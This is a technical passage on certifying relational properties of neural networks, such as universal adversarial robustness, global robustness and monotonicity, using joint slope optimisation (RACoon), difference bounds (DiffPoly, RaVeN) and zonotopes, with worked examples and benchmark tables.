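Cancellation is in fact the only way in which weighting several runs can beat separate bounds. For given slopes, we can rewrite G as

G = Σᵢ λᵢ(bᵢ − ε‖aᵢ‖₁) + ε(Σᵢ λᵢ‖aᵢ‖₁ − ‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖₁).

The first sum is an average of the separate bounds, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The second part is never negative, and it is positive only if some input coordinate has coefficients of opposite signs in two runs with positive weight. In an image, brightening such a pixel lowers the bound in one run and raises it in the other. With slope 1 and equal weights on Question A, the separate bounds of −0.75 and −0.5 average to −0.625, and the second part adds 1.

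If a perturbation harms all runs in the same way, its effects don't cancel, so the joint bound is no better than the best separate one. In that case the property may well be false.

Averaging can also fail when the property is true. Suppose the shift in Question A may be as large as 4. The network still misclassifies input 0 only for d below −0.25 and input 4 only for d above 0.5, so no shift defeats both. The larger margin is never below 0.25. Now compare the two extreme shifts:

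| Shift d | Margin of input 0 | Margin of input 4 | Weighted average is positive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | λ < 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −3.5 | λ > 7/8 |

No weight satisfies both conditions, so G cannot be positive for any slopes. Minimising the weighted average exactly or adding more linear bounds for each run would not help, because the true margins are not convex functions of the shift, and duality closes the gap only for the linear bounds that replace them. Splitting the range of shifts at zero removes the problem here, because input 4 is always correct for d ≤ 0 and input 0 for d ≥ 0.

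### When the joint optimum is better

Banerjee and Singh prove that the maximum of G is at least as large as the best bound that separate optimisation can give. Their proof puts weight 1 on the run with the best separate bound and weight 0 on the others, which makes G equal to that bound. On Question A, the maximum of G is 0.375 and the best separate bound is −0.25.

They also give a condition under which the joint optimum is strictly better. Optimise each run's slopes separately, and let i be the run with the best resulting bound. It is enough that averaging run i equally with some other run j improves on it:

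½(bᵢ + bⱼ − ε‖aᵢ + aⱼ‖₁) > bᵢ − ε‖aᵢ‖₁.

In their simplest example, bᵢ = bⱼ = 0 and aᵢ = −aⱼ, with nonzero coefficients. Each separate bound is then negative, but the average is zero for every perturbation.

The condition is sufficient but, as the paper states, not necessary. On Question A, with the separately optimised slope of 0, the left side is −0.375 and the right side is −0.25, so the condition fails even though the joint optimum is larger by 0.625. The condition misses this improvement because it tests only whether averaging helps with the slopes that separate optimisation chose, and the improvement requires different slopes.

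The same failure also occurs on real networks. Banerjee and Singh took a pair of random images for each of four small convolutional networks, two on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, and compared the bounds after each optimisation step. Joint optimisation proved that each pair had no common adversarial perturbation, while separate optimisation proved this for none of them. Passing the separately optimised bounds to the linear program did not produce a proof for any pair either. For one of the MNIST networks, it raised the bound from −0.2 to −0.05, which is still negative. Four pairs are too few to show how often this happens, but the larger experiments below give a better idea.

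### Several rival classes

With more than two classes, an exact treatment would maximise a separate G for every way of picking one rival class per run. This is feasible only when there are few runs and classes.

RACoon optimises slopes for only one combination of rival classes, with one class per run. For each run it picks the class with the lowest initial bound, which is the class most likely to beat the correct one. It then maximises G for this combination and reuses the resulting slopes in the bounds for all the other classes. The reused slopes may give loose bounds for another class, but those bounds are still valid. A positive G for the chosen combination doesn't prove the property for the others, so the verifier checks the bounds for all rival classes together in a final mixed-integer program.

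### The complete algorithm

One could jointly optimise any of the 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets of k runs, which is more than a million for k = 20. Banerjee and Singh reduce this number in three steps.

First, RACoon bounds every run separately with fixed slopes and sets aside the runs that are correct under every perturbation. Second, it ranks the remaining runs by these bounds and keeps the k₀ runs closest to passing, since a bound of −0.1 needs less improvement from combining runs than a bound of −5. Third, it optimises slopes jointly for every subset of at most k₁ of these k₀ runs.

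The experiments use k₀ = 6 and k₁ = 4. This gives 6 single runs, 15 pairs, 20 triples and 15 sets of four, or 56 subsets in total. Their sizes add up to 156, so 20 steps on each subset require at most 3,120 bound computations for single runs. This maximum does not depend on k.

Each of the six runs belongs to 26 of the subsets and gets new slopes from each. Together with the initial bound, it can therefore have 27 linear bounds for each rival class. The final program uses all of them:

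minimise v + Σᵢ zᵢ, subject to

aᵢⱼₗ · δ + bᵢⱼₗ ≤ oᵢⱼ for every remaining run i, rival class j and linear bound l,

zᵢ = 1 if oᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here v is the number of runs set aside in the first step. Since the program minimises the count, it makes each oᵢⱼ as small as the constraints allow, which is the highest of the linear bounds at δ. A run can count as wrong only if all its bounds for some rival class are negative. The bounds may come from different subsets, so slopes that suited one pair of runs can help in a combination they were not optimised for.

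If the program used only the initial bound for each run and class, it would be equivalent to the one by Zeng and colleagues. Each further bound adds a constraint, which can raise the minimum but never lower it, so RACoon is never less precise than their method given the same initial bounds. The extra bounds add no binary variables.

### Certified accuracy and Hamming distance

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on publicly available convolutional networks with four to seven layers and between 60,000 and 2.5 million parameters. They averaged the results over ten draws, each of 20 images for MNIST or 10 images for CIFAR-10, and used only images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. The table gives the certified lower bounds on k-UAP accuracy. "Separate" means separate bounds from auto_LiRPA, and "shared" means the method of Zeng and colleagues, both with fixed slopes.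 CROWN-IBP, DiffAI and COLT are training methods that aim for certified robustness.

| Network and training | Radius | Separate | Shared | RACoon | RACoon's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 5.2 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall, adversarial | 0.10 | 70.5% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 4.3 s |
| MNIST IBPSmall, CROWN-IBP | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% | 2.0 s |
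| MNIST ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 56.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 4.0 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 2.7 s |
| MNIST IBPMedium, CROWN-IBP | 0.20 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 2.3 s |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 7.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, adversarial | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% | 5.6 s |
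| CIFAR-10 IBPSmall, CROWN-IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, COLT | 8/255 | 18.0% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 11.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 IBPMedium, CROWN-IBP | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% | 6.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

RACoon certifies more than the shared-perturbation method on every network, with gains from 3 to 22 percentage points. In three rows, sharing the perturbation with fixed slopes does not improve on separate bounds, but better slopes add 10 points or more in those rows. All three columns are lower bounds, so the table does not show how far the certified accuracy is below the true accuracy. It also cannot be used to rank the training methods, because the radius differs from row to row.

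The same verifier bounds the worst-case Hamming distance for strings of 20 binary digits, where a smaller bound is better. For an MNIST network with CROWN-IBP training and a radius of 0.3, the bound is 12 wrong digits when each run is bounded separately, 11 with the shared perturbation, and 3 with RACoon (all averages over ten draws). For a COLT-trained network at radius 0.2, the bounds are 17, 17 and 10. The improvement was smallest, at 2 digits, for the networks with ordinary, adversarial and DiffAI training.

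In most rows of the table, RACoon takes two to five times as long as the older shared-perturbation method, though its time in the table never exceeds 12 seconds for the whole set of images. With more images, RACoon can be faster. For 50 images and the MNIST network with ordinary training, it took 4 seconds, while the older method took 32. For 25 images and the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, it took 19 seconds, while the older method took 92. Banerjee and Singh explain that the older method keeps the runs that have already passed on their own in its mixed-integer program, which makes the program much larger.

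They also use the theorem by Zeng and colleagues to obtain lower bounds for the whole population of images, at 90 percent confidence. For the COLT network on MNIST, 50 sampled images give a population bound of 65.6 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for the shared-perturbation method. The sample contains only images that the network classifies correctly, so the bound applies only to the population of such images. Bounding overall accuracy would require multiplying this bound by the network's accuracy without perturbations.

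The advantage over the shared-perturbation method shrinks on some networks as k grows. For the MNIST network with ordinary training, it is 6 points for 20 images, 3 for 30 and 1 for 50. One likely reason is that RACoon always optimises slopes for six runs, so a larger share of the runs keep their initial bounds as k grows. But for the COLT network the advantage barely changes, falling from 16.5 points to 15.8.

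### How much comes from optimising jointly

RACoon optimises the slopes and does so jointly, so comparing it with fixed slopes shows only the combined effect of these two improvements. Banerjee and Singh also measured the components separately, which lets us distinguish the two effects. In the table, "program" means the final mixed-integer program with a shared perturbation.

| Network and training | Fixed slopes, program | Separate slopes, no program | Separate slopes, program | Joint slopes, no program | RACoon |
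|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 48.0% | 42.5% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, COLT | 69.0% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| MNIST IBPMedium, CROWN-IBP | 82.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, adversarial | 26.0% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 IBPSmall, CROWN-IBP | 17.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 20.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

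Over all 14 networks, RACoon certifies 10.1 points more on average than fixed slopes with the program. Separately optimised slopes with the program already achieve 5.4 of these points. Joint optimisation adds the other 4.7, and its contribution ranges from nothing on the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network to 13 points on the MNIST network with COLT training. Even this may overstate the effect of choosing slopes jointly, since RACoon also gives the final program many more linear bounds for each of its six chosen runs. (For the MNIST ConvBig network, the component results differ slightly from the main results, with 93 percent for RACoon instead of 91.5. The averages use the component results.)

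On three of the networks, fixed slopes with the program did better than separate optimisation without it. Accounting for the perturbation that all runs share helped more on these networks than improving the bounds for each run. On most networks with certified training, improving the bounds for each run helped more.

Joint optimisation can give useful results even without the final program. If G is positive for a pair of runs, at least one of them stays correct, so two such pairs with no run in common guarantee two correct runs. The final program adds 0 to 4 points to the results of joint optimisation and takes roughly another 0.5 to 4 seconds on most of the networks.

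A further test varied k₀ and k₁. On the MNIST network with ordinary training at radius 0.1, increasing the number of chosen runs from two to seven raised the certified accuracy from 26.5 to 34.5 percent. Allowing sets of four as well as pairs added at most one percentage point. With seven runs, it added nothing and increased the time from 5.1 to 8.2 seconds. Larger sets also added at most one point on an MNIST network with adversarial training. Optimising more pairs therefore seems a better use of computing time than optimising larger sets, at least on these networks. With the default of k₁ = 4, more than half of the subsets are triples or sets of four.

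Like the other verifiers of this kind, RACoon does not scale to networks for ImageNet. It is also incomplete, and Banerjee and Singh suggest combining it with case splitting, which the later verifier RABBit does.

### Are the runs linked at all layers?

Banerjee and Singh write that RACoon "utilizes cross-execution dependencies at all layers", and contrast this with earlier work that links the runs only at the input. The claim is true in one sense, because the slopes of hidden neurons in every layer and every run are variables of the same function G. The best slope for a neuron in one run therefore depends on the bounds of the others.

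RACoon has no constraint that relates a hidden neuron in one run to the same neuron in another. Backward substitution from the weighted average multiplies all coefficients in the layers of run i by λᵢ. A positive weight does not change their signs, so the sign rule selects the same upper or lower line for each neuron as it would for that run alone. The copies of the network share no neurons, so the coefficients of different runs are first added together at the input, where they all multiply the same δ. Only the slopes of the lower lines can adapt to the other runs. If every unstable ReLU had a negative coefficient, there would be no slopes to choose, and RACoon's bounds would be the same as with fixed slopes.

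The missing constraints may matter little for universal perturbations, because the k images are usually quite different, so a neuron's value in one run need not be close to its value in another. They matter much more when two inputs are close together, as in global robustness.

In question B, for example, there are no weights to choose because the property is a difference of outputs, so the joint method only optimises the slope for x′. Its best result is the 0.45 found earlier. No slope can do better, as the inputs x = −0.4 and x′ = −0.5 show. They are allowed because they are 0.1 apart. The upper bound on f(x) at x = −0.4 is 0.2. At x′ = −0.5 the ReLU's input is zero, so the lower bound on f(x′) is −0.25 whatever the slope, and the two bounds always differ by 0.45.

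A constraint on the difference between the two hidden values would exclude this combination, because the ReLU's true outputs at these inputs differ by only 0.1. In *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024) compute linear constraints of this kind between the hidden layers of different runs. Fukuda and colleagues describe RABBit as working on individual runs, whereas their own verifier works on the differences between runs.

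## Bounding the difference between two runs at every layer

On Question B, the best slopes still give a bound of 0.45, because the relaxation allows a ReLU's output to change by more than its input. This never happens in a real ReLU, and a verifier can use that fact by introducing difference variables. Each is a neuron's value in one run minus its value in the other, and the verifier bounds it layer by layer, along with the neuron itself.

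### How a difference passes through a layer

Suppose two runs enter a layer with the vectors y and y′. The weighted sums then differ by

z − z′ = (Wy + b) − (Wy′ + b) = W(y − y′).

The bias cancels and nothing needs relaxing, so affine layers carry a difference exactly.

For a ReLU, write Δz = z − z′ for the difference of the inputs and Δy = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) for the difference of the outputs. The ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1, so Δy lies between 0 and Δz:

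min(0, Δz) ≤ Δy ≤ max(0, Δz).

Both ends can occur. If both runs are active, Δy = Δz, and if both are inactive, Δy = 0.

When the verifier knows the sign of Δz, these limits are already linear. Otherwise Δz ranges over an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and the tightest linear bounds are

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the same as for a single ReLU, with Δz in place of z. The lower line joins the points (l, l) and (u, 0). Here l and u bound the difference between the runs, which may be tiny even if the neuron's value varies a lot.

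In Question B, the second and third ReLUs are inactive in both runs, and the input difference of the first is x − x′, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The upper line, 0.5(x − x′) + 0.05, has a maximum of 0.1, and the lower line has a minimum of −0.1. The certified bound is therefore 0.1, which equals the true value.

The difference bounds add a constraint missing from the two triangles behind the bound of 0.45, namely that the output must be nearly the same in both runs when the inputs are. For a tolerance ε, the difference bounds give ε, whereas the triangles alone give 0.75ε + 0.375, which never falls below 0.375 however close the inputs are.

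### Using the position of each run

A difference variable does not record where the two runs are. On the region [−1, 5], for example, all three ReLUs of the three-neuron network are unstable. With the same tolerance of 0.1, every ReLU has an input difference r = x − x′ between −0.1 and 0.1, and backward substitution gives

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ (0.5r + 0.05) − 0.875(0.5r − 0.05) − 1.125(0.5r − 0.05) = −0.5r + 0.15 ≤ 0.2.

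This bound of 0.2 is much tighter than the 2 from separate bounds, but it is twice the true value, because the slope of f never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The difference could reach 0.2 only if the first ReLU were inactive in both runs and the third were active in both, which would require each input to be both below −0.5 and above 3.

Bounds on the individual runs can exclude some of these combinations. In *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee and colleagues distinguish nine cases according to whether the ReLU is active, inactive or unstable in each run:

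| ReLU in the run with input z | ReLU in the run with input z′ | Output difference Δy |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Active | Active | z − z′ |
| Active | Inactive | z |
| Inactive | Active | −z′ |
| Unstable | Inactive | ReLU(z) |
| Inactive | Unstable | −ReLU(z′) |
| Unstable | Active | ReLU(z) − z′ |
| Active | Unstable | z − ReLU(z′) |
| Unstable | Unstable | ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) |

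The first four rows are linear, so the verifier can use them without error. In the other five, it replaces each remaining ReLU with its single-run lines. The bounds that depend only on Δz are valid in every row, and in the last row they are often much tighter than the single-run lines. In Question B, the first ReLU falls in the last row, and the single-run lines give 0.45.

### Comparing two networks

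Difference variables are also useful for comparing two networks on the same input, such as a network and a compressed copy. *ReluDiff* (2020) calls this differential verification. If the networks have weights W and W′ and biases b and b′, the difference after a weighted sum is

z − z′ = W(y − y′) + (W − W′)y′ + (b − b′).

The bias no longer cancels, and the middle term depends on the values in one of the networks, so the verifier also needs good bounds on those values.

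For example, suppose we round the output weights −0.875 and −1.125 of the three-neuron network to −1. The hidden layers stay identical, so all their differences are zero and only the middle term remains. For inputs in [−1, 5], it equals 0.125y₂ − 0.125y₃, where y₂ and y₃ are the outputs of the second and third ReLUs. Since y₂ lies in [0, 4] and y₃ in [0, 2], interval arithmetic bounds the difference by [−0.25, 0.5]. The true range is [0, 0.25]. Bounding the two networks separately would allow a difference of 2.25.

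The experiments in *ReluDiff* compare this approach with ReluVal and DeepPoly, which verify one network at a time and so had to analyse a combined network. *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses new convex approximations to tighten the bounds on the difference.

### Interleaved copies for global robustness

Wang and colleagues use difference variables to compare two inputs to the same network. The usual encoding for global robustness uses two copies of the network and connects them only at the inputs and outputs. Their interleaving twin-network encoding also connects every pair of corresponding hidden neurons. It relaxes each ReLU in one copy with the usual triangle and describes the other copy through the differences, using the two lines for Δy.

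Consider again their example

N(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₁)),

where each input coordinate may change by 0.1. The inputs of both inner ReLUs can change by 0.15, so the lines for their differences are 0.5Δz ± 0.075. Write r₁ and r₂ for the changes in the two coordinates. The input of the outer ReLU then changes by at most

0.5(r₁ + 0.5r₂) + 0.075 − 0.5(r₂ − 0.5r₁) + 0.075 = 0.75r₁ − 0.25r₂ + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

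For the outer ReLU, Wang and colleagues use the wider range for Δz, from −0.3 to 0.3, which interval arithmetic gives. The upper line for this range is 0.5Δz + 0.15, which gives their bound of 0.275 at Δz = 0.25. The range from −0.25 to 0.25 would give a bound of 0.25. The true value is 0.2.

To keep the optimisation problems small, their algorithm handles one neuron at a time, looking back only two or three layers to compute a range for the neuron's value and a range for the difference between the two runs. It can also keep some ReLUs exact, which requires binary variables, and it chooses those where the relaxation could cause the largest error. In the experiments, the algorithm kept half of the neurons exact in the small networks, which predict the fuel consumption of cars, and 30 per layer in the MNIST networks.

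The table compares the certified output change with the exact value where an exact solver finished. For the larger networks, it instead gives the largest change a gradient attack found on the dataset, so the true value lies between that change and the certified one. The tolerance is 0.001 for the fuel networks and 2/255 for MNIST. Each MNIST row shows one of the ten outputs.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Certified change | Exact value | Largest change found by attack | Time |
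|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 8 | 0.0657 | 0.0583 | – | 0.3 s |
| Fuel | 16 | 0.0653 | 0.0496 | – | 1 s |
| Fuel | 32 | 0.0673 | 0.0481 | – | 5 s |
| Fuel | 64 | 0.0731 | – | 0.0452 | 50 s |
| MNIST | 1,416 | 0.578 | – | 0.347 | 4.8 h |
| MNIST | 3,872 | 0.874 | – | 0.453 | 3.3 h |
| MNIST | 5,824 | 1.521 | – | 0.519 | 3.5 h |

For 32 neurons, the exact mixed-integer program took 74 seconds and Reluplex took more than a day. The certified change is 13 to 40 percent above the exact value on the small networks. On the largest network, it is almost three times the change the attack found, though part of this gap may exist because the attack missed larger changes.

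Wang and colleagues also use their bound in a simulated cruise control system, where a network estimates the distance to the car in front from camera images. The controller keeps a safe distance as long as the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The network's largest error on the dataset is 0.0730, and they certify that a perturbation of up to 2/255 per pixel changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. The sum, 0.1298, is below 0.14, so they conclude that the system is safe. However, only the 0.0568 bound is proved for all inputs. The error on an image outside the dataset might exceed 0.0730 even without a perturbation. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of up to 2/255, the total error never exceeded 0.14. With perturbations of 10/255, about 17 percent of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

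### DiffPoly

Wang and colleagues solve an optimisation problem for every neuron. DiffPoly, by Banerjee and colleagues, instead extends DeepPoly's backward substitution to differences, which takes much less computation. For every neuron and pair of runs, it stores a lower and an upper linear expression, plus numerical bounds, for the neuron's value in each run and for the difference between the two values. The linear expressions for a difference may contain both the values and the differences of earlier neurons.

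Backward substitution needs a single lower and a single upper expression for each quantity, but a ReLU often has two valid candidates, one from the nine cases and one from the range of Δz. DiffPoly inserts the numerical bounds into both and keeps the one with the tighter result. This is a greedy choice, and the discarded expression might have given a better bound at the output. (The paper says that the nine cases cover the formula of Wang and colleagues. In fact that formula corresponds to the bounds from the range of Δz, and the nine cases are what DiffPoly adds.)

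DiffPoly also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. By the mean value theorem, g(z) − g(z′) equals g′(c)(z − z′) for some c between z and z′. If the derivative g′ lies between m and M over the range of both runs, then

mΔz ≤ Δy ≤ MΔz when Δz ≥ 0,

and the inequalities reverse when Δz ≤ 0. If Δz can have either sign, the upper line joins (l, ml) to (u, Mu), and the lower line joins (l, Ml) to (u, mu). With m = 0 and M = 1, these are the lines for the ReLU.

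Bounds for smooth activations can be much tighter. For inputs between −1 and 1, the derivative of the sigmoid lies between 0.197 and 0.25, so a positive input difference determines the output difference to within about a quarter of its value. On a wide input range, the minimum derivative m approaches 0 and this advantage disappears.

### RaVeN and the combined program

Banerjee and colleagues built a verifier called RaVeN for properties that need more than a bound on one difference. It first bounds each of the k runs with an existing single-run method, then applies DiffPoly to every pair of runs. The final optimization program contains the relaxed network for every run, the constraints on the inputs and all the difference constraints, including those that DiffPoly discarded. Only the output condition needs integer variables, and five runs with ten classes need 55 of them, regardless of network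 size.

The paper's example shows what the difference constraints add. A network with inputs x₁ and x₂ has two hidden neurons,

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁),

and its outputs are p − q and q − p. The input (14, 11) belongs to the first class and (11, 14) to the second. The attacker may add the same perturbation to both, with up to 6 per coordinate. The question is whether this can make both wrong, where a tie counts as correct.

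| Method | Certified lower bound on the larger margin |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds | −13.25 |
| Shared perturbation, fixed linear bounds | −5.306 |
| Relaxed layers of both runs in one program | −1.564 |
| The same program with difference constraints | 0 |

The third row is also the best that a joint choice of slopes can achieve, because the dual of its program is the joint formula G and the ranges of the ReLU inputs are exact with only one hidden layer. Choosing slopes alone therefore cannot prove the property.

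With differences, the proof takes a few lines. Under any shared perturbation, x₁ is larger by 3 in the first run and x₂ is smaller by 3. The input of p is therefore larger by 6 in the first run, and the input of q is smaller by 9. Since a ReLU preserves order, p ≥ p′ and q ≤ q′, where the primes denote the second run. The two margins are 2(p − q) and 2(q′ − p′), and their sum is

2(p − p′) + 2(q′ − q) ≥ 0.

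So the two margins cannot both be negative. The bound of 0 is exact because the perturbation (−1, 3) makes all four ReLUs inactive and both margins zero.

### Results on universal perturbations

Banerjee and colleagues tested RaVeN on 20 random batches of five images for each network. The table shows the certified worst-case accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP at radius 8/255. MNBaB and α,β-CROWN are both single-run verifiers that split cases, and each had two minutes per image.

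| Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, each image separately | 16% |
| MNBaB, each image separately | 25% |
| RaVeN without difference constraints | 15% |
| RaVeN | 37% |

RaVeN took about 8 seconds per batch on this network, averaged over several radii, compared with 23 for MNBaB and 40 for α,β-CROWN. At radius 0.1 on an MNIST network of the same design, RaVeN certified 25 percentage points more than separate bounds or the shared-perturbation method.

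The results for strings of 20 binary digits are similar. For a ReLU network at radius 0.25, RaVeN proves that at most 10 digits are wrong on average, while MNBaB and α,β-CROWN prove limits of 18 and 18.5. For a tanh network at radius 0.3, RaVeN proves a limit of 15, compared with 20 from separate bounds and 19.85 from the shared-perturbation method. But for a sigmoid network with small perturbations, α,β-CROWN does better than RaVeN.

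Differences help so much here, even though random images are far apart, because their benefit depends on the distance between the two runs' inputs to each ReLU. Under a shared perturbation, the inputs of a first-layer ReLU with weights w differ between the runs by the constant D = w · (x − x′), where x and x′ are the unperturbed images. The positive and negative terms of D partly cancel. The perturbation can move each ReLU input by up to ε‖w‖₁, a sum of absolute values with no cancellation. Two very different images can therefore have overlapping input ranges at many neurons.

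For such a neuron, one can calculate when the difference constraints exclude anything. Let the run with the larger input have the range [l, u], so that the other has the range [l − D, u − D]. If the ReLU is unstable in both runs, the triangles allow the output difference to leave the interval from 0 to D by as much as

|l|(u − D)/(u − l).

The difference constraints remove this excess. They add nothing if the ReLU is always active or always inactive in either run, because the triangles already imply them. The excess shrinks as D grows and disappears when D reaches u. A larger perturbation makes more ReLUs unstable in both runs, which may explain why RaVeN's advantage on MNIST grows with the radius. Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how the gain depends on the distance between images.

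The difference constraints add nothing in Question A, because the first ReLU is always active for input 4. This ReLU's inputs in the two runs always differ by 4, so the difference constraints put its output for input 0 between d + 0.5 and d + 4.5, where d is the shift. The triangle already implies both limits.

### Monotonicity without a solver

For monotonicity, DiffPoly often needs no final program, because the property concerns the sign of a single difference. The three-neuron network is increasing on [−1, 1]. If x ≥ x′, the input difference of the first ReLU is not negative, so neither is its output difference, which implies f(x) − f(x′) ≥ 0. With separate triangles, the best lower bound on f(x) − f(x′) is −0.375, even though the program includes the constraint x ≥ x′.

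The paper's first test uses a small tanh network for the Adult income data, with five features in which the output should be monotone. Banerjee and colleagues split each feature's range into pieces and verified each piece separately. For small ranges, RaVeN proved monotonicity in 92 percent of cases and the earlier verifier Pasado in 94 percent. For the largest range, RaVeN proved it in 66 percent of cases and Pasado in 2 percent. DiffPoly alone was roughly as precise as Pasado and took 0.87 seconds, compared with 36.7 for Pasado and 4.23 for RaVeN.

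In a test on house prices with a ReLU network, DiffPoly proved 95 or 96 of 98 cases in 0.02 seconds. An earlier method designed for this property proved all 98 but took 0.25 seconds. According to the paper, α,β-CROWN could not verify monotonicity at all, but its results in the 2026 competition show that it now can.

### The cost of tracking every pair

Each difference is between two runs, and k runs form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five images, 190 for twenty and 1,225 for fifty. For a network with n neurons, Banerjee and colleagues give a worst-case running time of order k²n³ for all DiffPoly passes, and the final program has on the order of k²n constraints. The passes can run in parallel, but their implementation runs them sequentially.

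RaVeN's solver takes more than half of the running time on all but one of the image networks tested. On the CIFAR-10 network with 2.2 million parameters, RaVeN took 200 seconds per batch of five images, including 162 seconds in the solver. The shared-perturbation method took 37 seconds. A global robustness property has only one pair of runs, so the growth with the number of pairs does not affect it.

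Comparing every run with a single reference run would require only k − 1 sets of differences. The difference between two other runs is then the difference of two tracked quantities, so its bound combines the errors of both. Banerjee and colleagues describe another extension, which bounds any fixed linear combination of all the runs. It encloses each copy of a neuron between the same two parallel lines and adds up the errors. For a plain difference, however, this loses the advantage of DiffPoly. In Question B, the parallel lines have slope 0.75 and are 0.375 apart, so the bound is 0.75 · 0.1 + 0.375 = 0.45, the same as with separate triangles.

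Tight bounds on each run also matter, because with loose ones the verifier more often has to use a range for Δy instead of an exact expression. The bound of 0.2 on [−1, 5] shows the resulting error in a single layer, and such errors can multiply in a deep network. Later verifiers reduce these errors by using differential zonotopes, which relate the two runs through shared symbols, or by splitting cases on the difference variables.

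### Enforcing a property during training

Another option is to design the network so that relational properties are easy to verify, and to train it until they hold. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) does this with a large network h and two small trainable models that compute a lower limit a(x) and an upper limit c(x) for each component of h(x). It clips h(x) to these limits and passes the result to a linear function g, which gives the output N(x). A verifier can ignore h and let the clipped vector take any value between the limits. The computation needed for verification then depends only on the small models, however large h is.

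During training, a solver searches for two inputs that violate the property in this simplified model, and the loss function penalises the violation. After training, the algorithm keeps searching and adjusting the weights until the solver proves that no such pair exists. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach a proof, but it did for every network in the experiments. If it stops early, the solver still gives an upper bound on the violation.

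In one test, a network classifies whether an MNIST digit is a zero, and its output must change by at most η when each pixel changes by at most ε. An output above η or below −η is then certified, since no allowed perturbation can change its sign. The table shows results for 1,000 images. The SMiLE figures are averages over three values of η between 0.75 and 1.25. CROWN-IBP, included for comparison, trains only for robustness around the training images.

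| Radius ε | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, SMiLE | Certified accuracy, SMiLE | Certified accuracy, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.60% | 98.80% | 97.57% | 99.90% |
| 0.05 | 99.60% | 97.87% | 94.33% | 99.20% |
| 0.10 | 99.60% | 95.87% | 90.57% | 99.00% |

SMiLE reduces ordinary accuracy by up to 3.7 points here, and its certified accuracy is up to 8.4 points below that of CROWN-IBP. But it guarantees robustness for all inputs, and checking a new image requires only a comparison with η. SMiLE classified and certified the 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP. Its training took 7,717 seconds on average, about half as long as CROWN-IBP's. In fairness tests on three datasets, SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair's training method at similar or lower levels of unfairness.

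Francobaldi and colleagues note that ignoring h may enforce more than the property requires. A short calculation shows how much more. The simplified model treats the two runs independently, even when both receive the same input x. To satisfy the robustness property, any two vectors between a(x) and c(x) must therefore give outputs at most η apart. One of these vectors is a(x) itself, so

|N(x) − g(a(x))| ≤ η for every x.

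In the MNIST test, the small models are linear, so g(a(x)) is a linear function of the image. This function is positive when N(x) is above η and negative when N(x) is below −η. A linear classifier would therefore make the same prediction in every certified case.

The restriction is even stronger for monotonicity, because the property allows equal inputs and has no tolerance. All vectors between a(x) and c(x) must therefore give the same output, up to the solver's numerical precision. N(x) then equals g(a(x)), so the large network h has no effect on the output.

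## Zonotopes with shared symbols for pairs of runs

A difference variable alone does not record where the two runs are, so on the region [−1, 5] it gave a bound of 0.2 for the three-neuron network, twice the true value. Zonotopes express the neurons of both runs, and the differences between them, using the same symbols, so a verifier can narrow the position of both runs at once by narrowing a single symbol.

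### How a zonotope keeps track of dependencies

A zonotope is the set of all vectors c + Ge, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and every component of e lies between −1 and 1. The components of e are the symbols. Each neuron has one row of G, so its value is

z = c + g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ,

and its range is c plus or minus the sum of the |gᵢ|. To compute a weighted sum of neurons, the verifier adds up their coefficients symbol by symbol. This is exact, and effects that come from the same symbol can cancel.

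A ReLU that is always active or always inactive is exact too. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], the verifier adds a fresh error symbol e′:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

As e′ increases from −1 to 1, the right side rises from λz to λ(z − l). These two bounds are the parallel lines of Fast-Lin, and the error symbol e′ represents the unknown position between them.

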